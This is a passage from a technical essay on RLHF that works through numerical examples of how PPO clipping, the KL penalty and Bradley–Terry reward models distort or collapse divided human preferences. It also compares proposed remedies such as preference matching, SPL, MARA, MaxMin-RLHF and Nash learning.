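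Wu and colleagues (2023), who proposed a variant called Pairwise PPO, argue that PPO itself is not invariant to the constant. The clip is enough to show how this can happen. Take the South African prompt again, treat each answer as a single token, and start from 40% for Ramaphosa and 60% for Zuma. The correct advantages are +0.6 and −0.4. Now suppose that a constant remains in both of them. With ε = 0.2, and with exact averages so that sampling noise plays no part, PPO's objective peaks in different places:

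| Constant left over | Advantages | Probability of Ramaphosa at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.6 and −0.4 | 52% or anything higher |
| +100 | +100.6 and +99.6 | 48% |
| −100 | −99.4 and −100.4 | 52% |

With a leftover constant of +100, both advantages are positive. The objective stops rewarding increases in Ramaphosa's probability at 48%, where its ratio reaches 1.2, but still penalises any fall in Zuma's at full strength, so the policy stops there. With −100, the objective instead stops rewarding decreases in Zuma's probability when its ratio reaches 0.8, and the policy stops with Ramaphosa at 52%. With no constant left over, nothing pulls the policy back after Ramaphosa passes 52%. The human preference is the same in all three rows.

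Whether this matters in practice depends on the baseline. If every reward for a prompt rises by 100, the group average that GRPO subtracts also rises by 100, so the constant cancels exactly in every batch. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which the constant doesn't change. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses, which cancels the constant in the same way.

PPO's learned value function cancels a prompt's constant only as far as it has learned to predict that constant. Any remaining error acts like the leftover constant in the table. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that training the value function before starting PPO made runs more stable. Ziegler and colleagues set the mean reward to zero, but this subtracts the same average from the rewards of all prompts, so it cannot remove constants that differ between prompts.

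So the objection applies to PPO with a poor value function, but not to GRPO or RLOO. It also concerns only how training proceeds, since the constant doesn't change the policy it aims for.

### Whether clipping suppresses minority preferences

If clipping slows the growth of rare tokens, it may also suppress the responses that a minority of people prefer, but this is conjecture. The experiments above measured accuracy, reward, entropy and win rates. They did not compare how often a model gives each kind of response with the share of people who prefer it.

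Some evidence points toward the conjecture. Li and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues on training with checkable rewards, which found that the upper limit on the ratio lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. When the two limits are symmetric, the upper one has the stronger effect, and entropy falls even if the rewards are random. In that case, the policy narrows for reasons unrelated to anyone's preferences.

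Even if clipping narrows the range of responses, it could just as well protect a minority's preferred response as remove it. In the poem example, 73% of people prefer the rhyming version and 27% the unrhymed one. A reward model trained on everyone's choices scores the unrhymed poem lower, so its tokens tend to have negative advantages. For those tokens, the clip limits how fast the probability can fall. Qi and colleagues saw entropy collapse when they removed that lower limit for rare tokens. On this reasoning, clipping would slow the loss of the unrhymed poem, and the pressure against the poem would come from the reward and β.

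Rare tokens also correspond only loosely to rare opinions. An unrhymed poem can consist entirely of common words, and many rare tokens are mistakes. A direct test would be to train models on preferences from a population known to be split, varying only the clip range and keeping the reward model and β fixed, then count how often each kind of response still appears.

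## The view that the KL penalty distorts preferences even when the reward model is perfect

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the target distribution under the KL penalty would not match how people's preferences divide even if the reward model gave the right probability for every human choice. They therefore disagree with the Bayesian defence of the penalty, which treats that distribution as the right one to aim for.

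Xiao and colleagues' standard is preference matching, which requires a policy to give each response a probability proportional to $e^{r}$. The odds that the policy gives one response rather than another then equal the odds that people prefer it. The opposite extreme is preference collapse, where the policy almost never gives the response that a minority prefers. They ask for matching only on prompts with no single correct answer. One of their examples is a request to suggest a drink, which could be answered with coffee or tea.

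### An 80–20 split

Suppose that 80% of people prefer the coffee answer and 20% prefer the tea answer. The odds are 4 to 1, so a perfect reward model scores coffee higher than tea by log 4, or about 1.39. If these are the only two answers, the target distribution gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{coffee})}{\pi^*(\text{tea})}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{coffee})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{tea})}\times 4^{1/\beta}.$$

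When the reference model is evenly split, the first factor is 1. At β = 1 the policy then suggests coffee 80% of the time, which matches people's preferences. At β = 0.1 the odds are 4 to the tenth power, about a million to one, and the policy suggests coffee 99.9999% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the same example and notes that researchers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1.

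These figures assume that developers keep the Bradley–Terry scale of the reward. If they halved every reward, the policy would still suggest coffee 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1.

The reference model is rarely even, and its leaning changes the answer:

| Reference model's probability of coffee | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.1 | β that gives 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 99.999% | 0.39 |
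| 50% | 80% | 99.9999% | 1 |
| 70% | 90% | 99.99996% | 2.57 |
| 90% | 97% | 99.99999% | none |

In the last row, the reference model already favours coffee more than people do. The reward can only push coffee higher, so every value of β makes the mismatch worse. In the other rows, the value that restores 80% is

$$\beta=\frac{\log(\text{people's odds})}{\log(\text{people's odds})-\log(\text{reference odds})}.$$

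This value also depends on how people split. If they split 60–40 on another prompt, and the reference model gives the majority's answer a probability of 10%, β would have to be 0.16. Training applies one β to every prompt in a batch, so no setting can match preferences on all of them.

### How the reward and the reference model shape the target

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, separate the two influences by taking the logarithm of the ratio between any two responses:

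$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

The odds between two responses grow exponentially with the difference in their rewards. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other at β = 0.001, a value GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used. At such settings, the target distribution puts nearly all its probability on the responses with the highest reward.

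When two responses have the same reward, the last term is zero, so the target keeps the reference model's ratio between them at any β. Suppose people were evenly split between coffee and tea, and the reference model suggested coffee 10% of the time. The target would also suggest coffee 10% of the time. Lowering β would remove worse suggestions without changing the balance between these two. Half of the people would see their preferred answer a tenth of the time, even though neither group is a minority.

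When one answer has a higher reward but another is more likely under the reference model, β determines which one the policy favours. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a case with two good answers. One had a reward of 0.75, and the other had a reward of 1 but was about seven times rarer under the reference model. Their formula predicts that the policy gives the two equal probability at β = 0.132. The simulated policy favoured the common answer at β = 0.15 and the rare one at β = 0.10.

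Real reference models assign very uneven probabilities to responses. Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt in their dataset from Llama-2-7B and compared the probabilities the model gave them. One response usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability. The reward model's predicted preferences for the same pairs were much more spread out. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length is partly responsible, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks with every token.

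That explanation limits what the finding means, because comparing single pairs of responses does not measure how often a model recommends something. A long recommendation of tea might be billions of times less likely than a short recommendation of coffee, but a model can recommend tea in many different wordings, and how often it does so depends on their combined probability.

### Why another divergence does not remove the bias

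A natural response is to keep the penalty but measure distance differently. The KL divergence belongs to a family called f-divergences, each of which averages some convex function $f$ of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the reference model's responses. The ordinary penalty is the case $f(u)=u\log u$. Setting the derivative of the penalised objective to zero for each response gives

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\;(f')^{-1}\!\Big(\frac{r(y)-c}{\beta}\Big),$$

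where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Whatever $f$ is, the solution multiplies the reference model's probability by an increasing function of the reward. Equal rewards therefore still preserve the reference model's ratio, which is why Xiao and colleagues conclude that no f-divergence cures the bias. They add that the others do worse in one respect. With an even reference model and β = 1, only the KL divergence turns rewards into the exponential odds of the Bradley–Terry model.

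The choice of divergence can still change how much of the minority survives. GX-Chen and colleagues give the solution for the forward KL divergence, which swaps the two distributions and averages over the reference model's responses:

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}.$$

Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. For the drink prompt with an even reference model, this formula gives coffee 76% at β = 1, which is slightly too low. At β = 0.1 it gives coffee 96.5% and tea 3.5%, while the ordinary penalty gives tea a one-in-a-million chance. As β shrinks, the formula lowers tea's probability roughly in proportion to β rather than exponentially. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that coverage depends mostly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities, and less on the type of KL. Their claim is too strong for this example,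 though neither type matches preferences at small β. They also note that some implementations of GRPO may have estimated the forward divergence by accident.

### Replacing the reference model with an entropy term

Xiao and colleagues ask which penalty would make preference matching the exact optimum. Let $R(\pi)$ be a term added to each response's reward, depending only on that response's probability. Maximising $\sum_i\pi_i\,(r_i+R(\pi_i))$ subject to the probabilities summing to one requires

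$$r_i+R(\pi_i)+\pi_iR'(\pi_i)=\text{constant}.$$

At a matching policy, $r_i$ equals $\log\pi_i$ plus a constant. Substituting this and noticing that $R+\pi R'$ is the derivative of $\pi R$ gives

$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\big(\pi R\big)=-\log\pi+\text{constant},\qquad\text{so}\qquad R(\pi)=-\log\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The terms with $C_1$ and $C_2$ add the same amount for every policy, so only $-\log\pi$ matters. Its average is the policy's entropy, $H(\pi)$. The objective becomes expected reward plus entropy with a fixed weight of 1, so there is no β to tune. The optimal policy answers the drink prompt with coffee 80% of the time, whatever probabilities the reference model assigns.

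This objective failed on real text. After training with it, the small model OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is token by token, and a value in the thousands means near-random words. The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so meaningless strings vastly outnumber meaningful ones, and an entropy bonus rewards spreading probability across them. The reward model was trained on few such strings and may not score them low enough.

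The same problem appears in a milder form among sensible answers. Suppose coffee has three equally good wordings and tea has one. Preference matching gives each coffee wording 4 times the probability of the tea answer, so the policy recommends coffee 12 times in 13, or 92%. If a reference model divides its probability evenly between the two drinks, the KL-regularised target at β = 1 keeps the total for coffee at 80%, however many wordings share it. The reference model introduces a bias, but it also contains information about which strings are ordinary ways of saying something.

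Xiao and colleagues therefore use a hybrid, conditional preference matching:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(y)-\begin{cases}\log\pi(y) & \text{if }\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\ge\alpha\\[2pt]\log\dfrac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} & \text{if }\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)<\alpha\end{cases}\Big].$$

Text to which the reference model assigns high probability gets the entropy term, and other text gets the usual KL penalty. The experiments used PPO to train two models on a public dataset of 112,000 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each test prompt, two responses were sampled. The score is the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for the pair and the reward model's predicted preference, so zero is a perfect match. The table compares ordinary RLHF with the best threshold α in each setting.

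| Model and β | Divergence, ordinary | Divergence, matched | Length in tokens | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 108 → 254 | 4.8 → 5.6 | 1.05 → 0.79 |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 131 → 256 | 5.5 → 6.2 | 0.92 → 0.90 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 89 → 241 | 6.6 → 6.8 | 1.84 → 1.57 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 110 → 229 | 6.8 → 7.1 | 1.85 → 1.71 |

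The matched models came closer to the reward model in every setting, but much of the gap remained. A policy that always gave the answer preferred by only 20% of people would have a divergence of 1.61, about the same as the matched Llama model at β = 1. Responses became about twice as long, and their entropy fell even though the method adds an entropy term. Xiao and colleagues suggest the policy may be concentrating on text above the threshold.

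The large improvement for OPT, from 1.16 to 0.68, is evidence that the policy fits its target better, but not that it represents minorities better. Those runs used β = 0.1, and the target was the preference given by the reward divided by β. A policy that matched this target perfectly would suggest coffee 99.9999% of the time on the 80–20 prompt. The fall from 2.23 to 1.57 at β = 1 does not have this problem, but neither experiment compared the models with the actual division of opinion in a population.

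### Splitting the penalty into two parts

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model and give it a separate weight. The KL penalty has two parts:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\,H(\pi)-\beta\,H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The entropy term rewards variety, and the cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is larger when the policy produces text that the reference model finds unlikely. Ordinary RLHF gives both parts the same weight, so a developer who lowers β to loosen the hold of the reference model also removes the support for variety. Soft Preference Learning (SPL) gives the entropy its own coefficient, α (unrelated to the threshold above):

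$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]+\alpha H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}.$$

Setting α = 1 makes people's preferences count once in the policy, and a small β keeps the reference model's influence weak. The formula reduces to ordinary RLHF when α = β.

Compared with ordinary training at the same β, SPL raises every response's probability to the power β/α and rescales. Slocum and colleagues call α/β a global temperature because it flattens the distribution over whole responses, without changing their ranking. The usual temperature setting flattens the distribution of each next token separately, which lets rare tokens in and soon ruins the text. The researchers asked a model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. After DPO, both sample stories had a Dr. Amelia caring for her father. At a token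 temperature of 1.4, one story broke down into fragments of computer code. With SPL at a global temperature of 2, the names and relatives varied and the text stayed coherent, apart from a stray character.

The main experiments used a version of the DPO loss with the two coefficients separated, rather than PPO. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They report a better trade-off between diversity and quality than token temperature offers. They also report higher accuracy on hard mathematics problems with repeated attempts, and confidence levels on multiple-choice questions that better matched the model's accuracy.

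A simple example explains the mathematics result. Suppose 60% of preferred solutions to a geometry problem use one method and 40% use another, and only the less common method works. At β = 0.1 with an even reference model, the target uses the common method 98.3% of the time, so ten attempts have about a 16% chance of including the working method. Sampling the two methods at 60–40 raises that chance to 99%.

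SPL performed best at settings between ordinary training and α = 1, the value at which it would match preferences, because quality fell at high global temperatures. Slocum and colleagues suggest noise as one reason. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in their dataset, and if much of that disagreement is error, favouring the majority reduces the noise. Under the theory, a real minority preference and a set of mistakes are indistinguishable, because both reach the reward model as the same percentage.

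### Adjusting the reward of rare answers

GX-Chen and colleagues leave the penalty alone and change the reward. Their formula for the ratio between two responses also gives the reward difference at which both are equally likely. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) sets the rewards of good responses to produce that difference. It chooses a threshold τ for what counts as good, and an anchor $z$, which is the good response that the reference model finds most likely. The new reward is

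$$\bar r(y)=\begin{cases}r(y) & \text{if } r(y)<\tau\\ r(z)+\beta\big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) & \text{if } r(y)\ge\tau.\end{cases}$$

A good response that is one-ninth as likely as the anchor under the reference model gets an extra reward of β log 9, which exactly offsets the reference model's bias toward the anchor. The change takes two lines of code. GX-Chen and colleagues report better and more varied outputs from language models and from models that generate molecules, with either direction of the KL penalty.

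MARA suits problems with many right answers, since it makes all of them equally likely. It does not match preferences, because differences in reward above the threshold do not affect a response's probability. The following table shows the result of each remedy on the drink prompt, where 80% of people prefer coffee and the reference model gives it a 10% probability.

| Method | Probability of coffee |
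|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF, β = 0.1 | 99.999% |
| Preference matching | 80% |
| SPL, α = 1 and β = 0.1 | 76% |
| SPL, α = 0.2 and β = 0.1 (global temperature 2) | 99.7% |
| MARA, β = 0.1, both drinks above the threshold | 50% |
| MARA, β = 0.1, only coffee above the threshold | 99.999% |

A global temperature of 2 makes stories more varied but still nearly removes the tea answer at this β. A method can therefore make outputs more varied without accurately reflecting how opinion is divided.

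### Whether the expected reward is to blame

In January 2026, a rival account put the fault elsewhere. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the expected reward itself produces the collapse and that the KL penalty merely opposes it. They study a policy that chooses directly among outcomes and follows the exact gradient of the expected reward, with no penalty. The odds between outcomes $i$ and $j$ then change over time as

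$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_iA_i-p_jA_j,$$

where $A$ is the advantage. Each outcome's push is multiplied by its current probability, because the policy learns only from what it samples. A common good answer therefore gains faster than a rare one, which makes it more common still. From an even start on the drink prompt, coffee has an advantage of +0.69 and tea −0.69, and coffee gains until tea has disappeared.

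Sinha and colleagues add that this happens even when rewards are equal, but it does so only while the policy still produces something worse. If coffee and tea are the only possible answers and have the same reward, both advantages are zero and the odds between them don't change.

In the target formula, raising β always weakens the effect of a reward gap on the odds, so the near-certainty at β = 0.1 comes from the reward, and the penalty reduces it. Removing the KL term would eliminate minority answers entirely, although Slocum and colleagues attribute their loss to that term. The penalty does explain the leaning inherited from the reference model, because any mixture of equally good answers has the same expected reward, and only the penalty makes the policy keep the reference model's proportions.

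*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) defends the penalty by proving that the KL-regularised optimum gives some probability to every response that the reference model can produce, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but it rules out only the complete disappearance of a response, whose probability could still fall to one in a million.

Sinha and colleagues' remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. This cancels the multiplier in the equation, so the policy settles where probabilities are proportional to rewards. They tested it on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions. Ordinary GRPO ended up in one region, while the scaled version covered all four and reduced the distance to the intended distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid, the distance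 fell only from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

Making a policy's probabilities proportional to reward doesn't make them proportional to preference. For rewards learned from comparisons, the proportions aren't well defined, because comparisons don't fix the zero point. If coffee's reward is 1.39 and tea's is 0, such a policy always suggests coffee. Adding 1 to both rewards gives coffee 70%, and adding 10 gives it 53%. Using $e^r$ as the reward would solve this, giving coffee 80% whatever constant is added. The method is also hard to apply to free text, because it estimates each outcome's probability by counting it among the sampled responses. Long responses almost never repeat, so someone would first have to decide which ones count as the same answer.

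Some developers have dropped the KL penalty. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert describes current practice as using a small fixed β, or no KL term in many recipes for reasoning models. The recipes for GLM-5 and recent Kimi models omit it. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, and the final version has β = 0. Collapse there seems to mean that training breaks down over many steps of tool use, so the result provides little evidence about minority preferences. These recipes also rely largely on checkable rewards.

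### When the model cannot reach its target

These calculations all assume that the policy can represent the target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines what happens when it cannot, for tasks where an answer is either valid (reward 1) or invalid (reward 0). In theory, a small β does not reduce variety among valid answers. They all have the same reward, so as β approaches zero, the target becomes the reference model with its invalid answers removed and the relative probabilities of the valid ones unchanged.

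A language model may be unable to represent that distribution, since it has to produce the right proportions one token at a time. Always giving a single valid answer is much easier. When β is small, a slight gain in validity outweighs any loss of variety, so the best policy the model can represent may repeat a few safe answers.

Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens drawn from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens are the same, which makes 9 of the 27 valid. The policy conditions only on the previous token, so it has no access to the first token when it generates the last. At β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on one sequence. The ideal target gives about half of its probability to the six valid sequences that don't repeat a single token. Other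 policies with the same limitation came much closer to the target's proportions, but they produced more invalid sequences and scored lower on the objective.

The policy in this toy example is severely handicapped, whereas real language models can look back at everything they have written. However, a policy that could represent the target also collapsed when training started from the reference model at a small β. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β largely avoided the collapse. Dymetman calls the argument a qualitative prediction rather than a guarantee, and it covers only binary rewards. It implies that a trained model could lose more variety than the target formula predicts.

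He also shows that β is hard to interpret even without collapse. To reach 90% valid answers, β must be 0.23 if the reference model is valid 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is valid half the time. If the reference model is already at 90%, β must be infinite. He recommends choosing the desired share of valid answers and calculating β from it. The same approach would work for an 80–20 preference if developers knew, for each prompt, the split and how strongly the reference model already favors each answer.

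### Whether stopping early avoids the problem

Training usually ends before the policy reaches its target, so the target may overstate how much the trained policy distorts preferences. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping reduces the bias, and they infer from a 2023 talk by John Schulman that OpenAI used it. But they argue that early stopping cannot remove the bias, because training still moves the policy toward a biased target.

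An idealised run makes the reply more precise. Suppose there is no penalty and the log-odds between two answers grow at a steady rate equal to their reward gap. After time $t$, the odds are

$$\frac{\pi_t(\text{coffee})}{\pi_t(\text{tea})}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{coffee})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{tea})}\times 4^{\,t},$$

which is the target distribution with β = 1/t. Stopping at t = 1 would count people's preferences once, just as β = 1 does. With an even reference model, coffee would end at 80%. With a reference model that gives coffee 10%, it would end at 31%. Early stopping can thus undo the exaggeration of reward gaps, but the reference model's leaning remains.

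Developers often decide when to stop training by watching the KL divergence from the reference model, but this is a poor guide to whether the model still gives minority answers. If an answer has probability $q$ under the reference model, a model that always gives that answer has a KL divergence of $-\log q$. When the reference model is evenly split between two answers, that is log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). From the same even split, the divergence is 0.19 nats if the model gives one answer 80% of the time and 0.64 if it gives it 99% of the time. Even for an answer that starts at 10%, always giving it results in a divergence of only 2.3 nats.

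A limit of 0.01 nats per token allows 1 nat over a 100-token response. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary RLHF models ended with a KL divergence of 0.00 to 0.05 from the reference model. These figures must be averages per token, because the entropies reported beside them are far too small for whole responses. For the two Llama models at β = 1 and β = 0.1, they come to roughly 1 and 7 nats per response, more than enough to turn an even split into a certainty.

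Changes in tone, format and length also add to a policy's KL divergence, so a run with a modest total might barely change the policy's answers to a question that divides people. The total doesn't show how much of the divergence comes from style and how much from a shift in those answers, and averaging over prompts hides the difference further. If one prompt in ten concerns a matter of opinion, and the policy goes from an even split between two answers to a single answer on every one of them, the average KL divergence rises by only 0.07 nats.

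## The view that a single reward cannot represent plural or changing values

Preference matching tries to correct the objective but takes the reward model as given. Other critics object to the reward model itself, because it reduces many people's judgments to one number per response before PPO starts. They argue that no choice of β, clipping range or optimiser can recover the information lost in that step.

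Three answers are enough to show the problem. Suppose the possible answers to the drink prompt are coffee, tea and juice, and people fall into three equal groups:

| Share of people | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Coffee | Tea | Juice |
| One third | Tea | Juice | Coffee |
| One third | Juice | Coffee | Tea |

Suppose each person ranks coffee, tea and juice consistently, but two thirds of people prefer coffee to tea, two thirds prefer tea to juice, and two thirds prefer juice to coffee. The group's preferences are then intransitive, so no single set of rewards can match all three majorities. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three drinks the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair. With equal rewards, the target distribution is the reference model, so the policy learns nothing from these comparisons, however many there are.

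It is unclear how common such cycles are. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that a cycle somewhere in the preferences becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows. Any such proof depends on assumptions about how people's rankings vary, and a population that mostly agrees about which answers are good will have few cycles among the answers that matter.

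### Why the reward follows average win rates

A single reward can also misrepresent preferences that contain no cycle. Suppose 55% of people prefer coffee to tea and tea to juice, while 45% prefer tea to juice and juice to coffee. Each row below gives the share of people who prefer that drink to each of the others.

| | Over coffee | Over tea | Over juice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
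| Tea | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Juice | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

Most people prefer coffee to tea, and most prefer coffee to juice. But tea gets the highest reward if labellers compare every pair equally often. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these figures gives tea a reward of 0.53, coffee 0 and juice −0.99. The reward model then predicts that 63% of people prefer tea to coffee, when only 45% do. If the reference model gives each drink equal probability and β = 0.1, the target distribution gives tea a probability of 99.5%.

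Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the general result. The learned rewards put responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. The reason is visible in the loss. At its minimum, the derivative with respect to each response's reward is zero, which requires

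$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma(r_a-r_b)=\sum_{b\neq a}P(a\succ b).$$

The left side is the number of wins the reward model predicts for response $a$, and the right side is the number $a$ actually gets. A response with a higher reward always has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins.

The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function that can give any response any value. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) stresses the last condition. A real reward model is a neural network that uses the same parameters for all responses, so its ranking may differ from the Borda order.

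Choosing tea can be defended, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 45% of people rank coffee last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the Borda count as favouring consensus candidates and smoothing over sharp disagreement. People who think the winner should be the option that beats every rival one-on-one, known as the Condorcet winner, will choose coffee. Both rules have long had defenders. A more serious criticism of RLHF is that its developers adopted one of these rules without deciding to.

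The outcome also depends on how often each drink appears in the comparisons, which has nothing to do with anyone's tastes. Suppose labellers compare responses drawn at random, with coffee and tea equally common. Tea gets the highest reward if juice makes up more than a tenth of the draws, and coffee does if juice makes up less, even though juice is nobody's favourite in either the 55% group or the 45% group.

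People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the coffee drinkers all claimed to like tea least, tea's average would fall to 45% and juice's would rise to 50%, leaving coffee first with 55%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF inherits this known weakness of the Borda count.

One defence is that, in practice, several people rarely vote on the same pair of responses. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a 2025 proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does respect majorities when a single person labels each pair. But one person's choice is a poor guide to what a divided population prefers. In the example, a single labeller would choose tea over coffee 45% of the time.

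### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison records which response someone prefers, but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Training on the users' feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms the students who needed the information.

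Comparisons record which response users prefer, but not how strongly they prefer it. Suppose that mentioning the grant benefits the 20% of users with low incomes by 10 units each and annoys everyone else, who lose 1 unit each. The average benefit is then 1.2 units, but 80% of comparisons go against mentioning the grant. The comparisons would be the same if the low-income users gained 1 unit each and everyone else lost 9.

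Siththaranjan and colleagues call the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's judgments but is not an input to the reward model. They prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The learned rewards do rank responses by average utility if the differences between people act like random noise with the same distribution for every response. The grant does not meet this condition, because people differ much more over it than over ordinary advice.

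Taking the strength of people's preferences into account also has risks. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and that the Borda count gives extreme utilities less weight than an average would.

### Serving the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) consider groups with different preferences in *MaxMin-RLHF*. A reward model trained on the groups' pooled data learns the average of their preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. If 80% of people always choose coffee and 20% always choose tea, the model gives coffee an 80% probability of being chosen. That is 20 percentage points too low for the majority and 80 too high for the minority.

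Their impossibility theorem gives a lower bound on how much reward a group loses under a policy trained on a single reward, compared with a policy trained for that group alone. The bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks, and it is larger when β is small. The theorem assumes that rewards are linear in a bounded set of features. The loss is not due only to the use of a single reward, because if two groups want different things from the same prompt, any policy that answers them identically will fall short for at least one of them, even if it was trained with several reward models.

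Chakraborty and colleagues therefore change what the single policy aims for. Their objective maximises the reward of the worst-off group:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

When the data do not record which group each person belongs to, the method estimates the groups by assigning each person to the reward model that best explains their choices, retraining each reward model on the people assigned to it, and repeating both steps. It then trains the policy in rounds. In each round, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and applies a PPO update using that group's reward model.

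In the larger of their two experiments, GPT-4 labelled the data, with prompts that gave it the tastes of one group or another. As the ratio of majority to minority data in the training set rose from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy on the minority fell from 70% to 42%, which is worse than guessing. For one of three pairs of groups, the next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred the trained policy to the starting model, Tulu2-7B.

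| Training | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward, groups mixed 10:1 | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Single reward, groups mixed 1:1 | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Max-min | 57.5% | 60.0% |

The max-min runs seem to have used evenly mixed groups, so the 1:1 row is the fairer comparison. Max-min beat that baseline for all six groups, by 0.8 to 8 points. But the test used only 50 prompts, which gives a win rate near 50% a standard error of about 7 points. These results show the damage from unbalanced data more clearly than the benefit of the max-min objective.

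Max-min also depends on the zero point of the rewards, which comparisons do not determine. Suppose coffee drinkers get a reward of 1 for coffee and 0 for tea, and tea drinkers get the reverse. Without a KL penalty, the max-min policy suggests each drink half the time. If we add 1 to all of the tea drinkers' rewards, they are never worse off than the coffee drinkers, so the policy always suggests coffee. Identifying the worst-off group therefore requires choosing a zero point and scale for each group.

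### Nash learning and cycles

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, drop the reward model altogether. They train a preference model, which reads two responses together and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. It can represent a cycle, because it does not have to give each response a score of its own. The policy's goal is to hold its own against any opponent:

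$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons. For the three equal groups of drinkers, this policy suggests each of the three drinks a third of the time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) connects this approach to maximal lotteries, a voting rule that can assign probabilities to several options instead of choosing a single winner.

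Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium reflects a diverse population better than the highest reward does, and that it is more stable. Suppose the group that likes coffee best shrinks to 30% and the other two grow to 35% each. The equilibrium becomes 30% coffee, 40% tea and 30% juice, while a policy that maximises the Bradley–Terry reward switches to juice every time. This contrast depends on leaving out the KL penalty. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives each drink equal probability, the ordinary RLHF target is 56% juice, 29% tea and 15% coffee.

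Nash learning produces varied answers when majority preferences form a cycle. When there is no cycle, it can serve minorities worse than the Borda count does. In the 55–45 example, a majority prefers coffee to each of the other two drinks, so the unpenalised equilibrium always suggests coffee, and 45% of people get the drink they like least. On the 80–20 prompt, it would likewise always give the answer the majority prefers.

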